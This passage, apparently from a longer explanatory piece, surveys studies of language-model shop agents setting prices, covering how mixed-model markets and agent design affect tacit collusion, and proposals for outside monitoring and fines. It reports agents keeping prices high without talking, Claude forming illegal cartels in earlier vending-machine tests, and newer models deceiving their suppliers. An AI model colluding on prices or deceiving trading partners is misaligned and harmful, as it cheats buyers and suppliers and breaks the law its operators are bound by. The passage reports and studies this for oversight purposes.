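The GPT shops were no better for buyers. Their prices drifted above 2.05, and they lost so many customers that they gained nothing from the higher prices.

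On average, markets with a mixture of models were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Collusion was significantly below the single-model average only when each of the four shops used a different model. Gemini tended to make mixed markets more collusive because its prices started highest and stayed highest, while Claude made them less collusive by lowering its prices after its rivals lowered theirs.

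Despite those high prices, Gemini ranked third in earnings in mixed markets, behind DeepSeek and Claude and ahead of GPT. The other shops charged a few cents less than Gemini and took some of its customers. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its price after a new undercut only about one time in five, too rarely to deter undercutting much. Lee points out that this matters for the law because the firm that raises prices may not be the one that profits.

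Lee's independent study supports Anthropic's finding that agents can keep prices high without talking, and it reports the prices and profits needed to distinguish collusion from competition. But Lee used cheap models with reasoning set to the minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

How a shop uses its model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where the cheapest seller takes every customer, as in the example with 100 buyers. Agents that saw the full price history, including their rivals' prices, and chose a price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents received a summary of past results and set only the probability of each price for the next 25 rounds. When these agents played against copies of themselves, prices moved towards cost. Bichler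 and colleagues therefore warn competition authorities that checking the model and its instructions is not enough.

Training can also affect whether agents collude. Anderson reports that Claude had formed illegal cartels in earlier vending-machine tests, and that Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these three newer models did not collude in the same kind of simulation in September 2026. All three did deceive their suppliers, however.

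### Making collusion unprofitable

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that collusion can arise when every agent successfully pursues the goal it was given. Testing agents one at a time would then miss it. They propose that an outside body monitor the agents while they work and penalise forbidden conduct. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in another kind of market, in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the agents' prompts did not.

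Rosenschein and Genesereth needed enforcement to make agents keep their deals, but here enforcement has to make the shops' price agreement not worth keeping. In the example with 100 buyers, each shop gains about 150 a round from the agreement, so an expected fine of more than 150 a round would remove the reason to join. The owner of an online marketplace would be well placed to watch for such agreements, but may not want to stop them. If the owner took a 10% commission, competing shops would have to charge about 11.11 to cover their costs, and the owner would collect about 111 a round. If the shops agreed to charge 20, the owner would collect 120.
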